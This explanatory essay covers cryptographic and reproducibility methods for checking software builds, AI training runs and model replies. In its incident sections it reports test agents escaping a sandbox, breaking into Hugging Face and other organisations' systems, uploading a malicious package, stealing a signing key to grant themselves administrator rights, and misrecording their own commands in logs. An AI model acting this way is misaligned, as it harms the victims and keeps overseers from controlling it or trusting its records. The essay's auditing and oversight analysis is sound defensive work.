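A signature on a finished program doesn't show where the program came from. in-toto is a format for signed statements about that history. Each statement names an object by its hash and makes a claim about it, such as that a certain service compiled the program from a certain version of the source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records. Level 1 requires only a build record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service, rather than the programmer's own computer, to produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the programmer's build instructions. That separation helps if an outside company runs the service, but a large AI developer may run its own. Outsiders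 don't have to rely on the service if they can rebuild the program from source and get the same file.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose similar statements for training. A developer would sign a list of the datasets, training code, software versions, settings and type of chip, and tie it to the hash of the resulting model. Before a company let a model into its systems, a verification step would examine the signatures and quarantine any model without sufficient evidence. The paper includes an evaluation plan but no results yet. According to the paper, developers rarely bind such claims cryptographically to the models they describe.

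Signed training records could help an author who suspects that a developer trained on her novel. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to their training data using a zero-knowledge set, which lets them prove either that an item is in the set or that it isn't. Such sets give every possible item one fixed position, which the developer computes with a secret key and outsiders can check. To prove that the novel is not in the set, the developer shows that its position is empty, without revealing anything about the other items. An ordinary Merkle tree can't do this, because a record could be anywhere in it.

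The proof of absence shows only that the set contains no exact copy of the novel. A copy with one altered comma would have a different position, so the search would miss it. The developer could also have trained on a book that it left out of the set. Ruling that out requires evidence that links the committed data to the training run.

#### Media

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching signed records to images, video and sound. Each record contains a hash of the content and statements about its origin and edits, for instance that a generative model created it or that somebody cropped it. Since 2023, Leica has sold a camera that signs its photographs, and OpenAI has attached C2PA records to generated images since 2024.

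The signed records attached to OpenAI's images come close to supporting a reply claim. A valid record shows that OpenAI's service signed the image, but an outsider still has to trust OpenAI about which model produced it. A missing record shows very little, because a screenshot doesn't carry the record over and many websites remove it when users upload a picture.

#### Agent actions

Developers can choose among cryptographic tools for agent logs, but nothing comparable to a web browser requires them to use one. One option is SCITT, a general framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force for putting signed statements into a transparency log. In 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore over SCITT for signing models, partly because SCITT was at an early stage and not yet suitable for production.

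### Who held the records of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies later published accounts of what the agents had done, using records held by several parties.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that the company had detected the attack through its own monitoring and analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company could tell that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, but not which model was behind it.

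Hugging Face's fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline partly from logs the agents had left on a machine outside both companies, which they had used as a base. It retrieved some of these logs while stopping the attack, then matched the actions in them with entries in its own platform logs.

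The link to OpenAI came from comparing two companies' evidence, without using signatures or a transparency log. On July 20, according to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same account, and the network name of an OpenAI server, in its investigation. This is good evidence for the action claim because neither company controlled the other's records and Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI.

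Hugging Face's records were much less informative about what happened inside OpenAI. In its timeline, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" and infers that the aim was to steal the solutions to the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. METR could see this because it had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

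OpenAI supplied all of that material. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI looked up. There was far too much text for them to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

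Meta also reported that a model had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed, based on the company's own transcripts, that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. They may still have had logs they could search once they knew what to look for, but Anthropic's post doesn't report what they found. In one incident Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, whose security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. Outsiders have more to check in that incident than in a break-in the victim missed, because an upload to a public registry leaves traces outside Anthropic.

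Sometimes the tester holds the evidence and does not need the developer to report anything. On July 28 security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test. The institute investigated all 122 runs of the test and reported 19 unauthorised actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs.

### False entries, missing entries and misused keys

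If OpenAI had signed every line of the transcripts as it arrived, it would have signed some false lines. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had deliberately misrecorded. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that a log can be wrong even when the developer is honest, because the AI system may influence its own record.

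A transparency log would have been more useful against later tampering. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over a server system that held their messages, and OpenAI copied the messages on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. If outsiders had held a signed root from July 13, anyone could have checked whether the messages up to that date had changed since.

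Certificate Transparency deals with false entries by exposing them to someone who knows the truth. Google recognised the Thawte certificate as false because Google had never ordered one. Hugging Face could play the same role for an agent log, since it can compare the entries with what happened on its own servers. The organisations that never noticed Claude's intrusion would have been poor monitors, at least until Anthropic alerted them. If an action stays inside the developer's systems, there may be no outsider with evidence to compare with the log.

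Missing entries are a harder problem. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs before its July disclosure. In September it reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It had found them while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed them, and the company found no further case as serious as the four. That is a claim that something is absent, and Anthropic held the records, designed the search and supplied the model that reviewed the transcripts. It has published one of the transcripts and agreed to give METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. A Merkle log of all 481 million would let METR confirm that nobody had removed any since the company published the root, but it would not reveal a run that the company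 had never logged.

METR could look for omissions in the OpenAI case because the agents' messages and their transcripts recorded the same events. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that its set of agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity. The test works only for actions that left a message, and OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

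The published remedy for omissions is to block anything that lacks the required record. Browsers reject an unlogged certificate, and the checkpoint that Tan and colleagues propose would quarantine a model without signed records. This works when someone has to accept an object before it is useful, but an agent's command can take effect without such acceptance. Hugging Face's servers carried out the agents' commands regardless of whether OpenAI had recorded them.

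Anyone who holds a signing key can use it to sign something false. OpenAI reports that during the July incidents, agents obtained the signing key of an internal server and issued themselves administrator credentials, which the server accepted as genuine. Stolen passwords and tokens create a similar risk for published models. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, some of which could have let a stranger upload models under another publisher's name.

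Sigstore reduces this risk by using single-use keys and short-lived certificates. Someone who takes over a publisher's Google account could still get a valid certificate, but the resulting signature would appear in the public log, where the publisher can notice and report it only if they watch the log.

None of these measures stops a developer from signing a false entry. But if evidence collected outside the developer's control later contradicted the entry, the developer would struggle to disown it in court.

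## Reproducible builds of software and models

Outsiders who can rebuild a program don't have to rely on a signed build record. Programmers write source code that other people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Most users install the binary. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, points out that nobody, including the people who compiled the binary, really knows how it corresponds to the source code. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites the compromise of the software company SolarWinds as evidence that the danger of a mismatch is real.

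A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can create a bit-for-bit identical binary. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. For example, a compiler may write the build time or the name of its working folder into the file, so two honest builders get different hashes.

### Rebuilding Debian

Debian is a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages. When its servers compile a package, they record the exact versions of the tools they used. Anyone can run a rebuilder, a server that uses the same versions to compile the source code again and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. If the two match, nobody tampered with the package on Debian's build server, unless somebody also tampered with the rebuilder in the same way.

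More rebuilders make that less likely. In May 2026, Levsen, who works on Debian's rebuilding service, asked an audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him, and urged them to set up their own rebuilders. Debian had five or six by then. Reproducible Builds, a project that coordinates this work across operating systems, has described repro-threshold, a tool that installs a package only if enough of the rebuilders a user trusts have reproduced it.

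In Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). By January 2014 the figure was 67%. These are the shares that Levsen reported in May 2026:

| Debian version | Packages for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors | Packages that are the same for every processor |
|---|---|---|
| Forky (in development) | 97.2% | 98.3% |
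| Trixie (stable) | 95.6% | 91.7% |

A different service varies the build conditions to find out what causes mismatches. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of Debian forky's packages for Intel and AMD processors as reproducible on that test.

In the same month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of forky if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and holds back updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. The team can grant exceptions, and for now it tolerates older packages that have never been reproducible. The few per cent of packages that are still not reproducible matter to a careful user, because a tampered package could be among them. In Levsen's example, 60 of a computer's 2,268 packages were not reproducible.

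Python, used for most AI software, is well behind on reproducible builds. Cannon notes that its packaging system has no defined way to do them. In a study summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and colleagues examined 12,180 popular PyPI releases. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers' own tool, which ignores differences that its rules class as harmless, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source code matched. However, a verifier who relies on it also has to trust those rules.

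Software can also stop being reproducible over time, which is a problem for a litigant who asks for a rebuild years later. The same report covers a study of 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible, some as early as 2018. The researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% were still reproducible. Most of the failed builds needed other software that was no longer available.

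### Thompson's compiler problem

If everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same tampered compiler, their builds will match but all contain the same hidden code. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described how a compiler can add hidden code to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, while all the source code stays clean. Reading the compiler's source code won't reveal the tampering, which persists when that code is recompiled with the tampered compiler.

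David Wheeler's answer, which he set out in full in his doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), is to bring in an unrelated compiler. Suppose the makers of compiler A say that they built it by running its source code through A itself. A sceptic who has another compiler, T, can test this in three steps:

1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result B. The files A and B will differ, because T translates programs into machine instructions in its own way. But they should behave identically, since both come from the same source code.
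2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B.
3. Compare the result with A. If A is honest, the two files are bit-for-bit identical, because compilers that behave identically turn the same source code into the same file.

The test works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. T can contain bugs, or even have been tampered with, as long as it lacks the particular hidden code that would conceal the changes in A. Wheeler ran the test on the widely used GNU C compiler, using an Intel compiler as T. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is safe.

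### Why two training runs differ

Training a model is harder to reproduce than building software. A programmer can remove a time stamp from a binary because the program doesn't depend on it, but training relies on arithmetic that gives different answers on different machines.

Computers do most of the arithmetic in training with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in that order, using the common 32-bit format, gets 1. If it adds −100,000,000 and 1 first, the exact result of −99,999,999 rounds back to −100,000,000, because the format can hold only every eighth whole number at that size. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

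Training a model involves many long sums. A GPU, the chip used to train most large models, may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds the terms in order. The results usually differ only in their last digits. But each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the difference carries forward and the hashes of the final weights don't match.

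*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn dealt with this and several other causes when it built a model whose training anyone can repeat. Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, RepOps, and its training software make every machine follow the same convention.

| Operation | Why machines disagree | Gensyn's convention |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a long list | Each type of chip groups the numbers differently | One fixed order |
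| Multiplying two numbers and adding a third | Some machines round once, at the end, and others round twice | Always round twice |
| Handling numbers extremely close to zero | Apple's GPUs treat them as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default | Treat them as zero |
| Drawing random numbers | Each platform has its own generator | Compute each number from a seed and its position in the sequence |
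| Taking an average | Some machines divide, and others multiply by a rounded reciprocal | Always multiply |
| Combining results from many GPUs | The order depends on how many there are and how they are connected | One fixed order |

The second row is easy to reproduce with a calculator that keeps two digits. It rounds 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 to 1.7, so subtracting 1.7 leaves 0. If it rounds only at the end, 1.69 − 1.7 gives −0.01.

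#### Determinism on one machine

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. Most machine-learning software offers a deterministic mode, which lets a developer repeat its own run. But a verifier with different chips could follow the same training procedure correctly and still get different weights, so a mismatch between the hashes of the weights would not prove the developer's claim false.

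In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, Hu, Huang and colleagues describe a fully deterministic mode for verl, a program for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The mode typically slows training by 10–30%, and by more if a second model assigns the rewards. They recommend it for debugging and research and advise developers to leave it off in production. It doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns, because the tools take a different amount of time in each run, so the model receives its requests in a different order.

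Developers also benefit from comparing runs bit for bit, because it helps them find faults. On a training run with about a thousand GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, a warning sign appeared after more than 3,000 steps, and five days of experiments failed to explain it. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a rare timing error that had corrupted a few rows of numbers on one GPU. The system described in the paper takes short fingerprints of the intermediate results in two runs and finds the first place where they differ. It has helped diagnose about 20 such problems at ByteDance, and in a separate mode it has caught more than 21 cases in which hardware silently corrupted data. Zhou and colleagues think full determinism adds too much overhead for production, so they control only the variation that is easy to avoid.

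Chip errors matter to outsiders too, because they can leave an honest developer with a step that nobody can reproduce. Allowing a margin for such errors is risky. Zhou and colleagues argue that no single tolerance suits every part of a model, and that a generous one can hide small but systematic mistakes.

### Open-1B

In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. The company also published the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and software for checking any step of the training run. Training on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

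An outsider who wants to repeat a training step needs the same data in the same order. Ordinary training software shuffles the data differently if the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn defined a single stream of text, cut into windows of 4,097 tokens, that depends only on the list of data files and one seed (42). The number of GPUs affects which GPU reads each window, but not the order of the windows. The model's starting weights also come from the seed, so an auditor can rule out that Gensyn secretly started from a model it had already trained on other data.

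After every step, the software hashed the data, the weights, the gradients (the corrections to the weights) and the optimiser's state (the running record that determines the size of each correction). Gensyn published these hashes, along with a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

To check a step, an auditor loads the state from just before it and reconstructs the text the cluster used. The auditor's computer then does the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another, adds up their gradients in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and compares the hashes. This works on an NVIDIA graphics card, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. A hash does not contain the weights, so an auditor checking step 12,345 has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay the steps in between.

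Gensyn relied on the same property during training. Engineering problems interrupted the run, which resumed each time from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. The engineers compared the new hashes with the old ones to confirm that the run was reproducing its earlier results.

### What reproducibility cost

Gensyn compared its software with an optimised version of PyTorch, the standard software for training models, using the same model design and data. The fastest RepOps version does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while the PyTorch version uses 16-bit ones. These are the speeds in tokens per second, and how many times slower each version was than PyTorch:

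| Software | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 (12.2×) | 129,100 (8.8×) |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 (6.8×) | 217,500 (5.2×) |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash after every step | 40,000 (7.2×) | 169,400 (6.7×) |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate a slowdown of about five times, excluding hashing. The table's last row is closest to the released run, since auditors need the hashes. At PyTorch's speed on six machines, training on 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days instead of four weeks. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, and Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of that time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

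The gap is narrower on six machines mainly because a slow network slowed PyTorch, so a developer with a fast network might not see the same improvement. Gensyn's fixed-order method for combining results between machines performed worse than the standard one as the cluster grew. In a separate test on six machines, it took 2.8 seconds, while the standard method took 0.8 seconds for the same work.

Open-1B also performs worse than its nearest equivalent, averaging 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9. OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. Gensyn says it used less text because of the overhead and its limited resources. The 8-bit arithmetic may also have hurt performance, since the model's training loss (its prediction error) gradually diverged from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run with the same recipe.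 Gensyn has not shown what the overhead would be for a model hundreds of times larger.

### How much of the run outsiders can check

The paper does not report how long a replay takes, but its speed measurements suggest that a single H100 would need roughly 15 minutes to replay one step of about 4.7 million tokens, the step size for most of the run. Replaying the whole run on that GPU would take roughly two years and five months. Consumer hardware would take longer. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps.

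Suppose that Gensyn had altered one step, for instance by adding text that it never disclosed. All the later steps would still replay correctly, because they start from the weights that the altered step produced. Only an audit of that step would reveal the change. If outsiders check 1,000 different steps at random, the chance that they include the altered one is

1,000 / 80,957 ≈ 1.24%.

An auditor would have to check 76,910 steps for a 95% chance of detection. Steps the auditor replays on the way from a checkpoint count towards that total if their hashes are compared too, but each takes as long to replay as any other step. As with log records, random checks are much better at catching widespread changes than isolated ones.

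A single training step could be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of text can do it, and a typical step of their run contained 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Somebody therefore has to check every step before an audit provides the guarantee they describe, "that the model was trained exactly as declared". Eighty-one volunteers could do this by checking about 1,000 steps each, which would take each person roughly ten days on an H100. Everybody else would have to trust the volunteers' reports, as Debian's users trust rebuilders, but anyone who doubted a report could repeat the step.

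A complete audit would expose a book that the developer had left out of its published training data, which a signed list of that data can't do. If Gensyn had trained on a novel missing from the published stream, the step that used it would fail to replay. Once auditors had checked every step, a novelist could search the published data for their book, and finding no copy would show that Gensyn hadn't trained on one. Outsiders can rarely verify that a developer didn't train on something. Here they could do so only for this model, and the search might still miss a paraphrase.

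This check is possible only because Gensyn published everything. Its data came from four permissively licensed public collections and was mostly web pages. A company that keeps its data and weights secret can't offer the public the same check, though some methods for replaying selected steps of a confidential run try to get around this limit.

A further weakness is that auditors check Gensyn's work with RepOps, a library Gensyn describes as proprietary. This is similar to testing a compiler with itself. Running RepOps on chips from different manufacturers would expose many hardware faults, but not a flaw that Gensyn had built into every version. Wheeler's test depended on an unrelated compiler, and Donaghy and colleagues describe no unrelated version of RepOps.

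The audit also covers only pretraining, the long first run over general text. Commercial models are then trained further, often using reinforcement learning with tools, which Hu and colleagues could not make deterministic.

A harmful training recipe passes the audit if the developer follows it faithfully. Levsen makes the same point about software, saying that building an insecure program reproducibly does not make it secure. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases. Critics learn from the audit exactly which data to examine, but they still have to find the problem among 400 billion tokens.

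### Reproducibility as a licence condition

Gensyn and Debian chose to make their work reproducible. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues for making reproducibility an obligation. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, let people copy and change a program, but anyone who distributes it must also supply the source code under the same terms. Hatta argues that this requirement protected users only because a known process turns source code into a binary. But if a developer publishes a model's weights and its training code, nobody can tell whether the code produced the weights.

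Existing definitions of open AI don't require that outsiders be able to reproduce a model exactly. The Open Source Initiative's definition, from October 2024, requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Training on an equivalent dataset gives different weights, so their hash wouldn't match the original's. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires more at its highest level, including the raw data and intermediate checkpoints. Even with all of these, someone who repeats the training may not get exactly the same weights.

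Hatta proposes seven requirements. Developers would list every input, including the exact training data, and make training deterministic or state how much variation they allow. They would specify the hardware or supply software that removes its effects. Independent organisations would repeat the training, or at least run the model, and publish hashes of the results. Future systems that modify themselves would have to keep a signed log of their changes, and each new version would have to remain reproducible. Hatta treats reproducibility across versions as a research goal, since no existing design clearly achieves this. The last requirement is that the rules be affordable.

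One argument for changing the condition is that AI has made the old one easy to escape. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library under a copyleft licence, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the result under a permissive licence. One analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well to call the rewrite independent, and the legal question is unresolved. Hatta concludes that source code is becoming too easy to replace for copyleft to control, and that rules should apply to the process that produced a system.

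This argument also counts against a reproducibility licence. If a company can have an AI system rewrite a library to avoid sharing its source code, it can do the same with training software whose licence requires reproducible models. A company that writes all its own software never has to accept such a licence. The developers that outsiders most want to check would be among the least affected.

Developers also often can't legally redistribute their training data, because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work. Hatta accepts that fully reproducing a model with a trillion parameters is unrealistic at 2026 prices, and that strict rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply. He would start with small, specialised models, phase in the obligations, and let outsiders rebuild only samples of a training run, although the Open-1B figures show how much a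 sample can miss.

Hatta also suggests that governments require the first four items on his list for advanced systems used in public procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine. This seems more promising than a licence because it doesn't depend on copyright. Debian's release team could impose its rule because it decides what goes into forky, and a government has similar control over what it buys. A developer could still avoid disclosing its training data by not selling to the government.

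## Replaying selected steps of a confidential run

Anyone can replay a step of Open-1B because Gensyn published its data and checkpoints. A developer that keeps both secret can still let a single verifier, or a machine the verifier trusts, replay a few steps. Published schemes for doing this follow the same procedure:

1. **Commit.** The developer saves a checkpoint every few steps during training and hashes each step's data and results. It then gives the verifier a Merkle root that covers the whole run.
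2. **Challenge.** The verifier picks steps at random.
3. **Replay.** The developer supplies the checkpoint before each chosen step and the data used since then. Somebody checks these against the committed hashes, runs the training again and compares the result with the record.

So that a reply can be checked, the developer commits to the model's weights, the prompt and the results. In the replay, the model runs on that prompt again.

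As with logs, the developer must not be able to predict which steps the verifier will choose. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes drawing the steps with a random number that a public service publishes after the developer has handed over its commitment. The paper's prototype generates the numbers locally instead.

A checkpoint must hold the weights, the optimiser's state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. Without all of these, a checker can't reproduce a step even if the developer reported it honestly. As with Open-1B, checking one step usually means replaying every step since the last checkpoint.

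### Early schemes for training records

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and the verifier reruns some segments of the training, prioritizing those in which the weights changed most. Researchers later showed that early schemes of this kind accepted forged records.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, called proof-of-training-data. The verifier should be able to establish which data produced a model, even if the developer puts more computing power into a forgery than it used for training. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. The verifier checks the whole run with two tests that need little computing power, and replays only the segments that look suspicious.

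One test stops the developer from choosing a convenient starting point or data order. The developer must compute a seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training documents, ∘ means joining, and r is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs on the same data. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter of one document gives an unrelated order, so the developer can't swap in a false dataset and keep the rest of the record.

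The other test relies on short-term memorisation. A model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For each segment, the verifier measures how much better the model predicts the declared text than text it has never seen. In experiments with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, the advantage was greatest at the checkpoint straight after the segment that used the text. If a checkpoint doesn't show this peak, the developer probably didn't produce that checkpoint by training on the declared text. Running both tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting replays.

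The memorisation test can't find data that the developer left out of its declaration, because the verifier has no text to test. Replaying a segment that used the undeclared data would expose the omission, but the verifier has to pick that segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

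Statistics alone are a poor substitute for replay. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters and recorded summary figures for every step. None of the statistical detectors it tested could tell fabricated runs from genuine ones, but replaying random segments could. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the verifier also had to train a reference model. In total, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the network once, which would be too expensive for a large model.

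### Auditing a fine-tuning service

Many companies pay a developer to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the customer's data. The customer knows which data and settings the developer promised to use, but if the model is proprietary, the customer never sees its weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check the work.

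AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The developer records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check, and a trusted execution environment at the developer's site recomputes them. This environment is a part of a processor meant to run code that the machine's owner can't read or alter. It sends back only the results of the check, so the weights stay secret. Splitting the model by layers matters because a large model doesn't fit into the environment's protected memory.

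Depending on block size, AFTUNE slowed training by 11% to 28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the largest blocks, Qwen3-14B produced 179 gigabytes of records in about two minutes of training. Checking one of those blocks also took about two minutes, but many checks can run at once and they don't need GPUs.

The chance of catching a dishonest developer depends on how many blocks the deception affects. In Jin and colleagues' calculations for Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5% of blocks gives an 87% chance of catching a developer that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the developer altered a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, checking half of all blocks gives only a 50% chance. A customer worried about planted data can improve the odds of finding it by checking only the blocks where data enter the model. In one example, 1,401 planted texts affect at least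 22 of these blocks, and checking a tenth of all such blocks gives a 90% chance of detecting the planted texts.

ReplayAudit, a system Xia and colleagues published in November 2026, lets the auditor see the checkpoints and training data it needs. The auditor replays the selected steps on the same type of GPU with the same software and accepts only an exact match. The system covers LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

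In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals bit for bit. Of these, 900 came from Qwen2.5-7B, 900 from Llama-3.1-8B and 300 from Qwen2.5-14B. The deterministic software made training 9–11% slower in these runs, which used sequences of 512 tokens. A separate benchmark shows that the slowdown grows quickly with longer sequences:

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
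|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.4% | 37.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4% | 25.9% | 49.9% |

Hashing and saving records add at most about 1.2 percentage points to any of the overhead figures. Nearly all the rest comes from forcing the GPU to do its arithmetic in a fixed way. A developer that trains on long documents should therefore expect an overhead much higher than 9–11%.

The researchers also tried a complete audit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods: a wrong loss figure at step 19, a wrong figure for the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random. Seven passed, and then step 35 failed because the recorded weight change was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. The audit stopped there, so it never reached step 51. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other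 two falsehoods. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Random checks take little time relative to training only when the run is much longer than this one.

Xia and colleagues also tried to save time by checking steps with unusual figures more often. When the developer secretly changed the learning rate (which controls the size of each update), this cut the audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another, with the same chance of selecting an altered step. When the developer skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than choosing steps at random, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

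### Why the same prompt gets different replies

Replaying a reply should be simpler than replaying training, because the weights don't change between replies. But AI services often answer the same prompt differently, even when set to always choose the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines, describes giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

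The cause is the number of requests the server handles at once, known as the batch size. When a batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

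Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In Thinking Machines' test, it made all 1,000 replies identical. Estimates of how much it slows a system differ. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts the loss of speed at about 20%, citing Thinking Machines, but in the original post that figure covers only matrix multiplication. When the company tested a whole server running Qwen3-8B, producing 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions, or 62% longer. It had not put much effort into optimising either version. Cankaya also reports that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant software behind its V4 models. The slowdown evidently depends on how much engineering a developer puts in, and 20% is not a reliable estimate for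 a complete service.

### Recording the batch size and emulating the GPU

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids the slowdown by having the developer record the batch size, which adds one whole number to the log each time the model runs. The verifier also needs the exact weights, the type of GPU, the software versions and the way the developer divided the model among its GPUs. With all of these fixed, unmodified software gave identical bits on every run, except in certain routines for compressed weights, which add up results in whatever order the GPU's cores finish. The result could depend on how many other requests were in the batch, but never on their content.

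A verifier without the developer's type of GPU may also get different results, because different chips round differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the products 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 add up to 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and to 0.0020 on its A100. The researchers worked out the rounding rules of several NVIDIA chips by experiment and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, but did not build this into a complete model.

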